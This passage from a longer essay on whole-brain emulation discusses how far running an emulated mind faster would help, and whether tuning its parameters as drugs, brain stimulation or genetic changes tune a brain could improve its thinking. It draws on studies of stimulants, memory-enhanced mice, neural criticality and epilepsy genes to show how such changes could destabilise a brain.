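Even a very fast emulation would often have to wait. Suppose a share p of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on things that don't speed up, such as growing cells, training a machine or hearing back from a customer. If the thinking runs s times faster, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a project needs 90 days of thinking and 10 days of experiments, an emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 does the thinking in about two hours, but the experiments still take 10 days. The project finishes about 9.9 times faster, and no further increase in the emulation's speed could make it 10 times faster.

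| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain at a speed factor of 5 | At 20 | At 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 91 |

For most laboratory work, running an emulation 20 times faster than real time would give most of the benefit. Much higher speeds are worth far more in mathematics, programming and other fields that involve little physical work. Even programmers have to wait for their programs to run, however, and speeding up an emulation a thousandfold doesn't speed up its test programs by the same amount.

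The waiting time is fixed in the formula, but people with plenty of time to think could find ways to shorten it. They might replace some experiments with calculations, or plan experiments carefully enough to need fewer. If they also cut the 10 days of experiments to one, the gain would rise from 9.9 to about 92. Yudkowsky expected a very fast mind to look for quicker tools because its hands would otherwise slow it down. His example was molecular nanotechnology, which remains speculative.

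Distance is another limit. People notice a lag in conversation or in moving something when the response takes much longer than their own reaction time. If an emulation needs a reply within 0.1 subjective seconds, the signal has 0.1/s outside seconds to get there and back. At the speed of light, c, the greatest distance is

c × 0.1 / (2s).

At a speed factor of 5, this distance is 3,000 kilometres, so the emulation could work comfortably with colleagues across a continent. At 1,000 it is 15 kilometres, which matches Hanson's limit, and at a million it is 15 metres. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which would reduce the 15 kilometres to 10. Fast emulations could still send letters any distance, but they could meet in virtual reality only if their hardware were in the same city.

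Physical bodies would have to shrink too, because a human-sized arm can't move a thousand times faster. Hanson calculates that an emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time would find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall, which would be an awkward size for laboratory work.

### What extra thinking time buys

Running an emulation faster gives it more time to think but doesn't make it better at using that time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might change the result. The dog is an extreme case, but people also have problems they wouldn't solve in any amount of time, and nobody knows how many important problems are among them.

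Exams provide some evidence about the effect of extra thinking time over short periods. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004), in *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores*, removed questions from sections of the American college-entrance test but kept the time limit, giving some students about 50% longer for each question. On a scale from 200 to 800, this raised verbal scores by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30. Students who scored 400 or below gained nothing, and stronger students tended to gain more. Extra time seems to help people who have a method but haven't finished applying it, and to do little for people who don't know where to start.

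Chess players play better when they have more time to think. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to check grandmasters' moves and found more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in classical ones. Yet the best players at slow chess are mostly also among the best at fast chess. An average club player with a day for each move would make fewer blunders but probably still lose to a grandmaster who took a few minutes, because the grandmaster recognises positions that the club player has to work out.

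Time matters more on longer tasks. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead when both had eight. AI has improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to how people and AI compare now, but it shows that two minds can benefit very differently from the same extra hours. The experts could notice that an approach was failing and try another, while the agents more often got stuck. An emulated expert would presumably keep this advantage, at least over periods as long as those tested.

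None of these experiments lasted longer than a working day, while an emulation might have decades. Over that long a period, people learn new methods, drop bad ideas and return to old ones. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, and at a speed factor of 1,000 those years would take about two and a half days. Speed suits this work because each stage of a proof depends on earlier ones, so seven mathematicians couldn't have divided it up and finished in one year. But Wiles started from a result that Ken Ribet had just proved, a reviewer found a serious gap in Wiles's proof, and Richard Taylor helped him repair it. Without other mathematicians, he might have taken much longer or published a mistake.

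Speed is therefore most useful, compared with extra copies, when work has to happen in sequence or when one person has to keep all of it in mind. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast for similar reasons. He doesn't expect speed to make the economy grow much faster, which fits his view of costs. If an hour of subjective time costs the same at any speed, a fixed budget buys as much labour from a few fast minds as from many slow ones. That seems right for routine work but is less convincing for research, where a discovery made ten years sooner can benefit everyone in the meantime.

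### A fast mind among slower ones

An emulation running much faster than its companions would be very isolated. At a speed factor of 1,000, a five-second remark from a human would take 83 subjective minutes to hear. In the project with 10 days of experiments, the emulation would live through about 27 years while it waited for the results. Its operators could pause it, or slow it down for conversations, but it would lose its speed advantage during those conversations. People in long solitary confinement often deteriorate mentally, and an emulated human brain would have the same need for company.

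Companions at the same speed would solve much of this problem but would require more hardware. Hanson predicts that emulations would settle into a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the next, so that most of them could talk to others without changing speed. He also expects these speeds to become social classes, with faster emulations ranking higher. Faster emulations would age sooner in calendar time. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, and at 1,000 times real time, a subjective century takes about five weeks.

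In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagined speeding up an entire virtual society together with its surroundings. Its members would notice no change within it, because their clocks and colleagues would have sped up equally, and they would find problems no easier than before. The outside world would seem to them to have almost stopped. To people outside, the society would appear to produce centuries of work in months.

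That work would be most impressive in subjects that need only thought and computation. A society running 1,000 times faster than real time could do a thousand years of mathematics in one outside year and, unlike a lone fast mathematician, would have teachers, rivals and reviewers to catch mistakes. Its biologists would still have to wait for cells to divide, and its engineers for outside factories to build any new computers they designed. The wait for new computers affects whether fast minds could keep making themselves faster.

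## Tuning an emulation as drugs and stimulation tune a brain

The simplest way to change how an emulation thinks, and not just how fast, would be to adjust a few parameters, much as a drug makes some synapses stronger or some neurons easier to excite. Researchers have tried many such changes in healthy people and animals. The gains in people are mostly small, and some changes that help with one task hurt another. Software would allow much more precise adjustments than a drug does, so these results are only a partial guide to what tuning an emulation could achieve.

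### From a pill to a parameter

Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, is a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It blocks transporters, the proteins that carry dopamine and noradrenaline back into the cells that released them, so both chemicals stay outside the cells for longer. Suppose neurons keep releasing dopamine at the same rate, and the unblocked transporters remove it in proportion to its concentration. Blocking a share b of the transporters then changes the concentration from C₀ to

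C = C₀ / (1 − b).

Blocking half of them would double it. In a real brain, neurons partly offset the rise by releasing less.

Dopamine occupies a share of its receptors roughly equal to C / (C + K), where C is its concentration and K is the concentration that fills half of them. Doubling C raises the share from 20% to 33% if C starts at a quarter of K, but only from 80% to 89% if it starts at four times K. The same dose can therefore have quite different effects in two people, or in two regions of one brain.

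Froudist-Walsh, Bliss and colleagues (2021) modelled dopamine's effects on a monkey's cortex in *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory*. They measured the density of D1 receptors, the most common dopamine receptors in the cortex, in 109 areas. Their model covers 40 areas, each with excitatory cells and three types of inhibitory cell. When dopamine activates D1 receptors in the model, it strengthens inhibition on the excitatory cells' dendrites, the branches that receive input from other areas, and weakens inhibition on their cell bodies. It also strengthens the currents through NMDA receptors, which help a group of cells keep one another active. High levels of dopamine make excitatory cells fire less the longer they have been firing.

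The simulated monkey had to remember a picture it had just seen, which tests working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. With a moderate amount of dopamine, cells across the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex kept firing after the picture had gone, and the extra inhibition on dendrites kept distractions out. With too little or too much dopamine, the activity died away. The model's pattern of lasting activity matched experiments in 18 of the 19 areas that at least three studies had examined. But the match was about as good when Froudist-Walsh and colleagues shuffled the receptor map, and much worse when they shuffled the connections. The match is therefore good evidence for the model's wiring but little evidence that the dopamine part is right.

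Drugs can also alter plasticity. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, had 100 adults learn by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture. With two pictures in a block, people could remember the answers, but with five they had to rely more on slow learning from reward. People were more accurate on methylphenidate than on a placebo, and each rewarded answer improved their later answers more. In a mathematical model of learning fitted to the results, part of the gain came from a higher learning rate in people whose brains make a lot of dopamine, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of parameters tested. The learning rate is also a number that describes behaviour, and an emulation would have no single setting that corresponded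 to it, only the plasticity rules of a great many synapses.

To give methylphenidate to a detailed emulation, someone would lower the rate at which its transporters remove dopamine and noradrenaline. If the receptors and channels were accurate, the remaining steps would follow without further editing. A coarser emulation would have no transporters, so its operators would have to set the drug's net effect themselves. Monge-Asensio, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-receptor whole-brain modeling reveals affinity-driven chemoarchitectural mechanism of virtual atomoxetine action*, did this for atomoxetine, another ADHD drug. Their model treats each brain region as a unit with a gain, which determines how steeply its firing rises with its input. The gain of region i is

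M_i = 1 + w₀ + Σ_r w_r R_{i,r},

where w₀ is a constant, R_{i,r} is the amount of receptor r in the region, estimated from gene activity, and w_r is the weight the model gives that receptor. They fitted the weights to scans of 24 healthy people who took atomoxetine in one session and a placebo in another. A single number was enough to turn the placebo model into a reasonable drug model, if they shifted each receptor's weight according to how tightly that receptor binds. This is an economical description of a drug, but the people were resting in a scanner, so it can't show whether any change in gain made them think better.

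Setting one gain for a whole region also ignores differences between cell types. *Snudda* is a program for simulating the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions. In *Dopaminergic and Cholinergic Modulation of Large Scale Networks in silico Using Snudda*, simulated dopamine doubled the share of one cell type that fired, from 6% to 12%, and made another type less active. A coarse emulation would average these opposite effects and could be wrong about both cell types.

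### What stimulants do for healthy people

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough summary of single-dose trials. It combines 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy, well-rested people, mostly in their twenties. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary.

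| Drug | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Clearest gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibiting a response (0.27) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

An effect of 0.21 means the average person on the drug would score higher than about 58% of people on the placebo. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve cognition, but its estimated effect is the same as methylphenidate's, only less certain. They left out 22 papers that didn't report usable numbers. Many of those had found no effect, so the true averages are probably smaller. On the other hand, when a study had tried several doses, Roberts and colleagues used only the highest, which may not have been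 the best.

Laboratory tests measure one ability at a time, but Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) tested something closer to ordinary study in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*. Seventy-five students had 35 minutes to learn four short texts and took a 60-question exam the next day. One group took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before learning, one took it before the exam, and one took only placebos. The groups' results did not differ significantly, but the paper's title overstates this finding. Students who took the drug before the exam averaged 7.0 out of 10 and the placebo group 6.4, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. With about 25 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a gain of 1.4 points.

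The most discouraging result concerns harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults knapsack problems. Each problem had a set of items with different weights and values, and participants had to choose the most valuable combination that stayed within a weight limit. Picking items at random rarely works because there are so many combinations. Each person came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in random order, one per visit.

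People found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference to that, but they did make people try harder. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo, and they moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times per problem. But each move added less value, and the knapsacks they submitted were worth slightly less. Their first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

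The drugs also tended to reverse people's rankings on value gained per move, so those above average on the placebo tended to be below average on each drug, and vice versa. Luck alone doesn't easily explain this, because it would leave the placebo and drug scores unrelated, and they were negatively correlated. Forty people is still a small sample for such a strong claim, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone designs an emulation around it. It does show how easily a change could look like an improvement, since an employer who measured only the hours an emulation worked and the options it tried would have approved all three drugs.

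Stimulants may help mainly by making people more alert and willing to keep going. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of several thousand who hadn't. The differences were in regions that reflect wakefulness and reward, and resembled the effects of a longer night's sleep. Five healthy adults showed similar changes after taking methylphenidate. Taking a stimulant was associated with better test scores in children with ADHD and better grades in children who slept too little. Other children who took one had slightly faster reactions but no better grades or test scores. The children weren't randomly assigned to take stimulants, so other differences between the groups could have affected the grades. The finding that stimulants don't affect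 attention networks may also not apply to every drug. *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* reports changes in a network linked to sustained attention, although that network overlaps with the one for arousal.

If much of a stimulant's benefit comes from undoing tiredness, an emulation may not need the drug to get it. Its operators could save it after a good night's sleep and start a copy from that state whenever they had work to do.

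### Why the best dose depends on the person

Performance often follows an inverted U as the dose rises, improving up to a point and then getting worse. One explanation comes from Froudist-Walsh and colleagues' model, in which too little dopamine leaves the activity that holds a memory too weak to sustain itself, and too much makes the cells that carry this activity stop firing.

Suppose working memory is best at a dopamine level of 10 units and gets worse with the square of the distance from that level. A dose adds 4 units. A person who starts at 6 reaches the peak. A person who starts at 8 goes to 12, which is just as far from the peak, so their memory stays the same. A person who starts at 9 goes to 13 and gets worse. In this example, a dose helps only if it is less than twice the person's shortfall. If people who perform well tend to start near the peak, they will gain least from a standard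 dose and may get worse.

The averages in drug trials can hide such differences. In *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, Geurts, den Ouden and colleagues (2026) studied how much irrelevant pictures that people associate with winning or losing money distort their choices. They gave 100 healthy people methylphenidate after the participants had learned these associations, so the drug could affect their choices but not the learning. On average the drug had no effect, but it reduced the distortion in people with poor working memory and increased it in people with good working memory. *The effect of fampridine on working memory* cites a similar result for dextroamphetamine, which improved working memory in people who started low and impaired it in people who started high. Effects also vary with dose in animals. According to *Methylphenidate and sustained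 attention in rats*, low doses generally help rats pay attention, while high ones sometimes impair their learning.

Statistical effects can also make high scorers appear to gain least. A test with a maximum score leaves them little room to improve, and people who scored badly through bad luck will tend to do better next time whatever they take. The pattern also isn't universal. The learning-rate effect that Westbrook and colleagues reported appeared in people whose brains make more dopamine. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* reports that poor and middling performers benefited most, but contrasts this with an earlier methylphenidate experiment in which people with better working memory benefited most. The studies used different drugs, tasks and measures of baseline. An inverted U is a reasonable expectation for dopamine in the prefrontal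 cortex, but nobody can yet use it to choose a dose for a particular person.

In an emulation, someone could measure the whole curve by trying different levels on identical copies, then give each person the best level for each task. That should work better than a standard dose, and it could turn an average effect near zero into a real gain. Measuring the curve would also show how much adjusting this one parameter could help, since a person already at the peak would gain nothing from changing it.

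### Electrical stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, making the neurons underneath slightly more or less excitable. Researchers often combine it with practice, hoping to increase plasticity during learning. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults who all trained with either real or sham stimulation. Real stimulation improved working memory by 0.19 standard deviations more than sham. The benefit was clear on the tasks people had practised, but smaller and not statistically significant on other working-memory tasks. The difference between practised and unpractised tasks wasn't significant either, so broader benefits remain possible.

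A related technique uses current that alternates at a chosen frequency, usually to strengthen one of the brain's own rhythms. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found small benefits across 56 studies. Magnetic stimulation induces stronger currents and can make neurons fire. This often disrupts activity in the stimulated area, and researchers use that disruption to find out what the area does.

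These techniques are very imprecise. Much of the current from scalp electrodes flows through the skin, and the part that reaches the brain affects every type of cell in its path. *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* (Santander, Leslie and colleagues, 2024) also describes the best strength, duration and position of the current as still unknown.

Even perfect targeting wouldn't solve every problem, because improving one ability may interfere with another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which people learned new number symbols while researchers stimulated one of two brain areas. Stimulating one area helped people learn but made the new knowledge less automatic, while stimulating the other had the opposite effects. More accurate electrodes might prevent this trade-off if it arose because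 the current spread to neurons it should have missed, but not if both abilities draw on the same limited resource.

### Mice with better memories

Animal experiments show larger gains because researchers can alter a single molecule throughout an animal's life. Much of this work concerns the NMDA receptor, which opens only when a signal arrives at a synapse and the receiving neuron is already active. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes it as a coincidence detector. When the receptor opens, calcium flows into the cell and starts reactions that can strengthen the synapse. The NR2B subunit keeps the receptor open longer, so the receptor can link events further apart in time. Young animals have more NR2B than adults.

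In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene that were active in the forebrain. These "Doogie mice" learned faster and remembered longer than ordinary mice in several tests. *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* describes testing similar mice in a T-shaped maze, where they had to remember which arm they had just visited. After a one-minute delay, the altered mice chose correctly 75% of the time and ordinary mice 55%, when guessing would give 50%. After three minutes the figures were 64% and 50%. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) extended the finding to rats in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*.

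Changes to other genes also improve memory in mice. *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* lists several, including some that help aged animals. Many of them act on the same chain of reactions as NR2B, so combining them might improve memory less than their separate effects suggest.

Min Zhuo's group found that mice with extra NR2B reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to the lasting pain of inflammation. This was probably because the added gene was active across the forebrain, including regions that process pain. Limiting the change to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories of events, might avoid this side effect.

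A different side effect would be much harder to avoid. Synapses must weaken as well as strengthen, or useless connections interfere with useful ones. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor* compares mice with several altered versions of the receptor. Mice whose synapses strengthened more easily had better memories, but only if their synapses could still weaken normally. In one strain, synapses strengthened more but weakened less, and these mice remembered worse than ordinary mice. Restricting the change to the hippocampus wouldn't have helped, because the harm occurred at the synapses that store the memory.

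These experiments show that evolution left room for a large improvement on some memory tasks, at least in laboratory mice. They are weaker evidence about people. Remembering a turn in a maze for another two minutes helps a mouse, but nobody knows whether the same change would help a person learn physics. It might instead make them remember many unimportant details.

### Trading speed for accuracy

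Computer models can show how one setting might alter several abilities together. For *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (2023), Schirner, Deco and Ritter built personalised brain models of 650 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-scanning study. They adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until each model's activity resembled that person's scans. Participants with higher intelligence scores took longer over difficult problems, and slower solvers tended to have more closely coordinated activity between brain regions.

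The simulations suggested why. The model's decision circuit reached a decision before accumulating much evidence when the regions were poorly synchronised. Better synchronisation made it slower, but it held information more reliably and made fewer mistakes. Shifting an emulation's balance of excitation and inhibition might therefore make it more accurate, though it would also make it slower.

That trade-off is bad for a person who has to finish an exam, but the slowness might matter much less to an emulation. If its hardware ran twice as fast, it could take twice as much subjective time over each decision and still answer as soon as before. Faster hardware could compensate in this way for any tuning whose main drawback is slowness.

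The models are far from showing that this would work. They represent whole brain regions rather than individual neurons, and they explain differences among people who also differ in wiring, education and many other ways. Nobody has made a person more intelligent by raising their synchrony. An emulation might also be harder to adjust than the models, since a change that slows one decision circuit could disrupt others that depend on its timing.

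*Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* gives a further reason for caution. Its networks, based on the wiring of human, monkey and mouse brains, did best on a memory task when they had both cooperative and competitive links, especially when those links were arranged as they are in real brains. This suggests that the natural arrangement is already good at something useful, although the memory task is much simpler and more abstract than what people do.

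### What would change in an emulation

Roberts and colleagues mention that different abilities seem to need different doses, so any dose of a pill is a compromise between them. An emulation could use a separate setting for each ability, with each change limited to one region, cell type or task.

An emulation would have no liver to damage and no real heart to strain. Methylphenidate raised the students' blood pressure in the exam experiment, a side effect that an emulation's operators could leave out. Psychiatric side effects, such as paranoia, arise in the brain itself and would come with the change.

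Drug tolerance would be easier to control in an emulation but wouldn't vanish. People become tolerant partly because the body breaks a drug down faster, which wouldn't happen in an emulation, and partly because neurons respond to constant stimulation by removing receptors. An accurate emulation would do the same unless its operators held the number of receptors fixed. Some of these adjustments keep neural activity within safe limits, so switching them off could cause other problems.

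Resetting a parameter would take an instant, but it wouldn't undo what the emulation had learned while the parameter was altered. An emulation that had spent a subjective year learning with stronger plasticity would keep the resulting changes to its synapses after its plasticity returned to normal, unless its operators restored an earlier save.

Even perfect control over every parameter wouldn't remove the conflict between keeping information and updating it in the same circuit. Activity that resists distraction is also harder to replace when the person needs to think about something else. Synapses that change easily learn quickly but may lose old memories sooner. An emulation could switch between one setting for learning and another for using what it had learned, more often and more precisely than a living brain can. That could be a substantial advantage, but a brain already makes many such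 switches by changing its own neuromodulators as it wakes, concentrates or rests, so some of the benefit may not be new.

The small effects of existing drugs are weak evidence that tuning couldn't achieve much more. The three stimulants in Roberts and colleagues' analysis all act largely on dopamine and noradrenaline, and reach much of the brain at once. Doctors developed them to treat illness and limit the dose for safety. The trials usually gave everyone the same single dose, whatever their starting level. Most participants were healthy young adults, many of them students, who had less to gain than people with an obvious deficit. Trials like these might find an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations if these particular changes were nearly useless, or if good adjustments existed but a pill couldn't make them.

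But the same results give no reason to expect large gains. Better targeting might let everyone reach the peak of their dopamine curve, but the height of that peak depends on the rest of the brain. Changing other parameters could raise it, and whether many such changes would add up is a question about searching among variants. The best direct evidence of a large gain comes from the mice and concerns a few kinds of memory. In people, no drug or stimulator has turned an average reasoner into an exceptional one. To learn whether any parameter change could do that, researchers would have to try larger and more specific changes than doctors can safely make, and larger changes are more likely to stop a brain from working properly.

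## How altered parameters can cause instability and mental illness

Yudkowsky expected changes beyond the brain's normal range to go wrong quickly. *Growing Up is Hard* (2009) argues that each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and works properly only while they keep sending roughly the signals they send now. Evolution has tested this arrangement in an enormous number of brains, but only under the conditions those brains faced. Outside those conditions, a brain might still tolerate some changes by luck. The first two might work and the sixth fail because the earlier ones had used up whatever tolerance the brain had.

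The evidence supports a narrower version of this argument. Brains can withstand some enormous changes, especially when they have time to adjust, but altering a single type of channel or receptor can cause seizures, compulsions or psychosis. An emulation's operators could catch many failures that happen quickly, but would find it much harder to catch harms that take years to appear.

### The example of Williams syndrome

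Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects about 1 in 7,500 babies. Most people who have it are intellectually disabled and find spatial tasks very hard, yet they often talk fluently and are unusually friendly, even to strangers. Yudkowsky adopts the explanation of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who holds that the back of their cortex is too small while their frontal lobes are about the normal size, so frontal signals about people and speech dominate the others. Yudkowsky worries that enlarging the frontal lobes of a healthy brain would unbalance it in a similar way, though the change is tempting because frontal lobes grew larger during human evolution.

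Brain scans support part of Deacon's account. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, people with Williams syndrome have brains 10–15% smaller than average, and regions towards the back are disproportionately small. But the frontal lobes are affected too. Meda, Pryweller and Thornton-Wells (2012), in *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume*, compared 31 people with the syndrome and 50 without it. After allowing for head size, they found that those with the syndrome had less surface area in many frontal regions and thicker cortex in a few. *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that neurons are also less densely packed in one frontal area.

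Language skills in Williams syndrome are less striking than Yudkowsky suggests. He writes that children with the syndrome often speak early, but *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* puts their first words at about 22 months, roughly a year later than usual. Achimova, Musolino and colleagues (2026), in *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability*, found that 32 adults with the syndrome understood words such as "some", "all" and "or" nearly as well as other adults. The paper also cites an analysis of 38 studies in which people with the syndrome had weaker grammar than typically developing people of the same mental age.

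Experiments on mice cast more doubt on Deacon's explanation. The syndrome results from losing one copy of 26 to 28 neighbouring genes, and researchers can delete the matching genes in mice, all together or a few at a time. In the results Chen and colleagues collect, mice that lack one copy of either *Gtf2i* or *Gtf2ird1* are unusually sociable but have normal-sized brains. Mice that lack a different group of the genes have brains nearly 10% smaller but are less consistently sociable. If the friendliness came from a shrunken brain with large frontal lobes, the mice with smaller brains should be friendlier.

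Chen and colleagues link the friendliness to the circuit between the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in fear. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* describes an older disagreement about whether the problem lies mainly in the amygdala or in the frontal lobes, which may fail to restrain the urge to approach people. In either case, a change in one region would disrupt behaviour that depends on several, as Yudkowsky's general argument implies. But the syndrome gives no reason to think that larger frontal lobes would be harmful. It also affects the brain from conception, so it is a poor guide to adjusting an adult emulation.

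### How activity can run away

Neurons excite one another, so extra activity in one place can spread. Suppose each spike triggers m others on average, and each of those triggers m more. One extra spike then starts a cascade whose average size, including the first spike, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m),

as long as m is below 1. The table starts from m = 0.98 and assumes that a spike takes 4 milliseconds to trigger the next ones.

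| Increase in m | New value of m | Average cascade | What happens to extra activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.98 | 50 spikes | Falls by about two-thirds in 0.2 seconds |
| 1% | 0.9898 | 98 spikes | Falls by about two-thirds in 0.4 seconds |
| 2% | 0.9996 | 2,500 spikes | Falls by about two-thirds in 10 seconds |
| 3% | 1.0094 | No limit | Doubles every 0.3 seconds |

Even in the last row, most cascades would die out by chance. If the number of spikes that each spike triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, a cascade has only about a 2% chance of growing forever. But a brain produces so many spikes that such a cascade would start almost at once.

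The starting value is realistic. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, estimated m from spike timing in monkeys, cats and rats. Their estimates ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.98. They suggest that brains keep m slightly below 1 because this makes them sensitive to weak signals while keeping seizures unlikely. If they are right, raising m to make an emulation more sensitive would also reduce its safety margin against seizures.

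That margin varies between brain areas and states. Wilting and Priesemann cite an experiment on the visual cortex of awake mice that implies an m of about 0.72. The average cascade there would contain 3.6 spikes, and a 2% increase in m would raise that number only to 3.8.

The model also leaves out much of what keeps a brain stable. It treats all neurons alike and combines excitation and inhibition into one number, whereas in a brain extra excitation also drives inhibitory neurons, which then quiet the others. Real neurons need a moment to recover after each spike, and busy synapses can run short of transmitter. Nobody could set m directly, because it depends on many types of channel and synapse, so strengthening one receptor by 3% might change m by far less than 3%.

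The model fits seizures fairly well while they are happening. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* reports consistent evidence that brain activity is in the unstable range during seizures. In *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale*, a study of whole brains, a convulsant drug made large, long cascades more common.

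The model is less successful at predicting seizures. In *Assessing criticality in pre-seizure single-neuron activity of human epileptic cortex*, Hagemann, Wilting and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in 20 people with epilepsy. The side of the brain where the seizures began was no closer to m = 1 than the other side, and m didn't drift towards 1 in the 10 minutes before a seizure. The electrodes may have missed the small patch of tissue responsible. Each estimate also used 80 seconds of recording, which is too long to reveal a sudden change.

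### When small changes have large effects

Genetics provides clearer cases of one altered component destabilising a brain. Neurons fire spikes by opening sodium channels, and the gene *SCN1A* encodes a type that is especially important in inhibitory neurons. Losing one working copy can cause Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that starts in a baby's first year. *SCN1A-Related Epilepsies* (Moon and Eom, 2026) describes mouse experiments in which disabling the gene only in inhibitory neurons was enough to cause severe epilepsy and early death.

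Many epilepsy drugs work by blocking sodium channels, but these drugs can worsen Dravet syndrome, presumably because they weaken inhibitory neurons whose firing is already impaired. An emulation's operators might similarly try to make it safer by reducing the excitability of every neuron, but the network could become less stable if inhibitory neurons lost more activity than excitatory ones.

A related gene, *SCN2A*, makes a channel important in excitatory neurons. *Voltage-gated sodium channels in the nervous system* describes a mutation that changes one of the roughly 2,000 amino acids in this channel. The channel then opens too easily and closes too slowly, which causes uncontrollable epilepsy. In *Epilepsy-associated SCN2A (NaV1.2) variants exhibit diverse and complex functional properties*, Thompson, Potet and colleagues (2023) tested 28 disease-related versions of the channel in cultured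 cells. Many were overactive in some respects and underactive in others, which complicates the earlier view that overactive versions cause epilepsy in newborns while inactive ones cause autism and intellectual disability. Even detailed measurements of a channel may therefore not predict how it will affect a brain.

These small genetic mutations can greatly change how a channel works. One version that Thompson and colleagues tested carried only a fifth of the normal current. Four versions common in the general population behaved just like the standard channel. The mutations therefore show that the brain depends heavily on certain parameters, but they are poor evidence that changing one of those parameters by a few per cent would do harm.

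The same mutation can also affect people very differently. Moon and Eom describe families in which one relative has only had seizures during fevers and another has Dravet syndrome. Testing a tweak on one person's emulation might therefore be a poor way to judge whether it is safe for somebody else's.

Drugs can change what people want. People with Parkinson's disease lose the cells that produce dopamine and have increasing trouble moving. Dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors, help with movement, but some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. The DOMINION study (Weintraub et al., 2010) assessed 3,090 patients and found at least one of these problems in 17.1% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. The study observed patients at a single point in time, so it can't establish on its own that the drugs caused the compulsions, but they often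 fade when patients reduce the dose or stop.

One explanation is that Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine supply to movement circuits sooner than the supply to reward circuits. A dose that suits the movement circuits may then be too high for the reward circuits. An emulation would let someone limit the change to movement circuits, which might avoid the problem. But they would have to know about the problem first, and doctors prescribed dopamine agonists for years before they recognised it.

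Deep brain stimulation, another treatment for Parkinson's disease, uses electrodes implanted beneath the cortex. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutch man who could move well with the stimulator on but became manic. With it off, he was mentally competent but severely disabled. Doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

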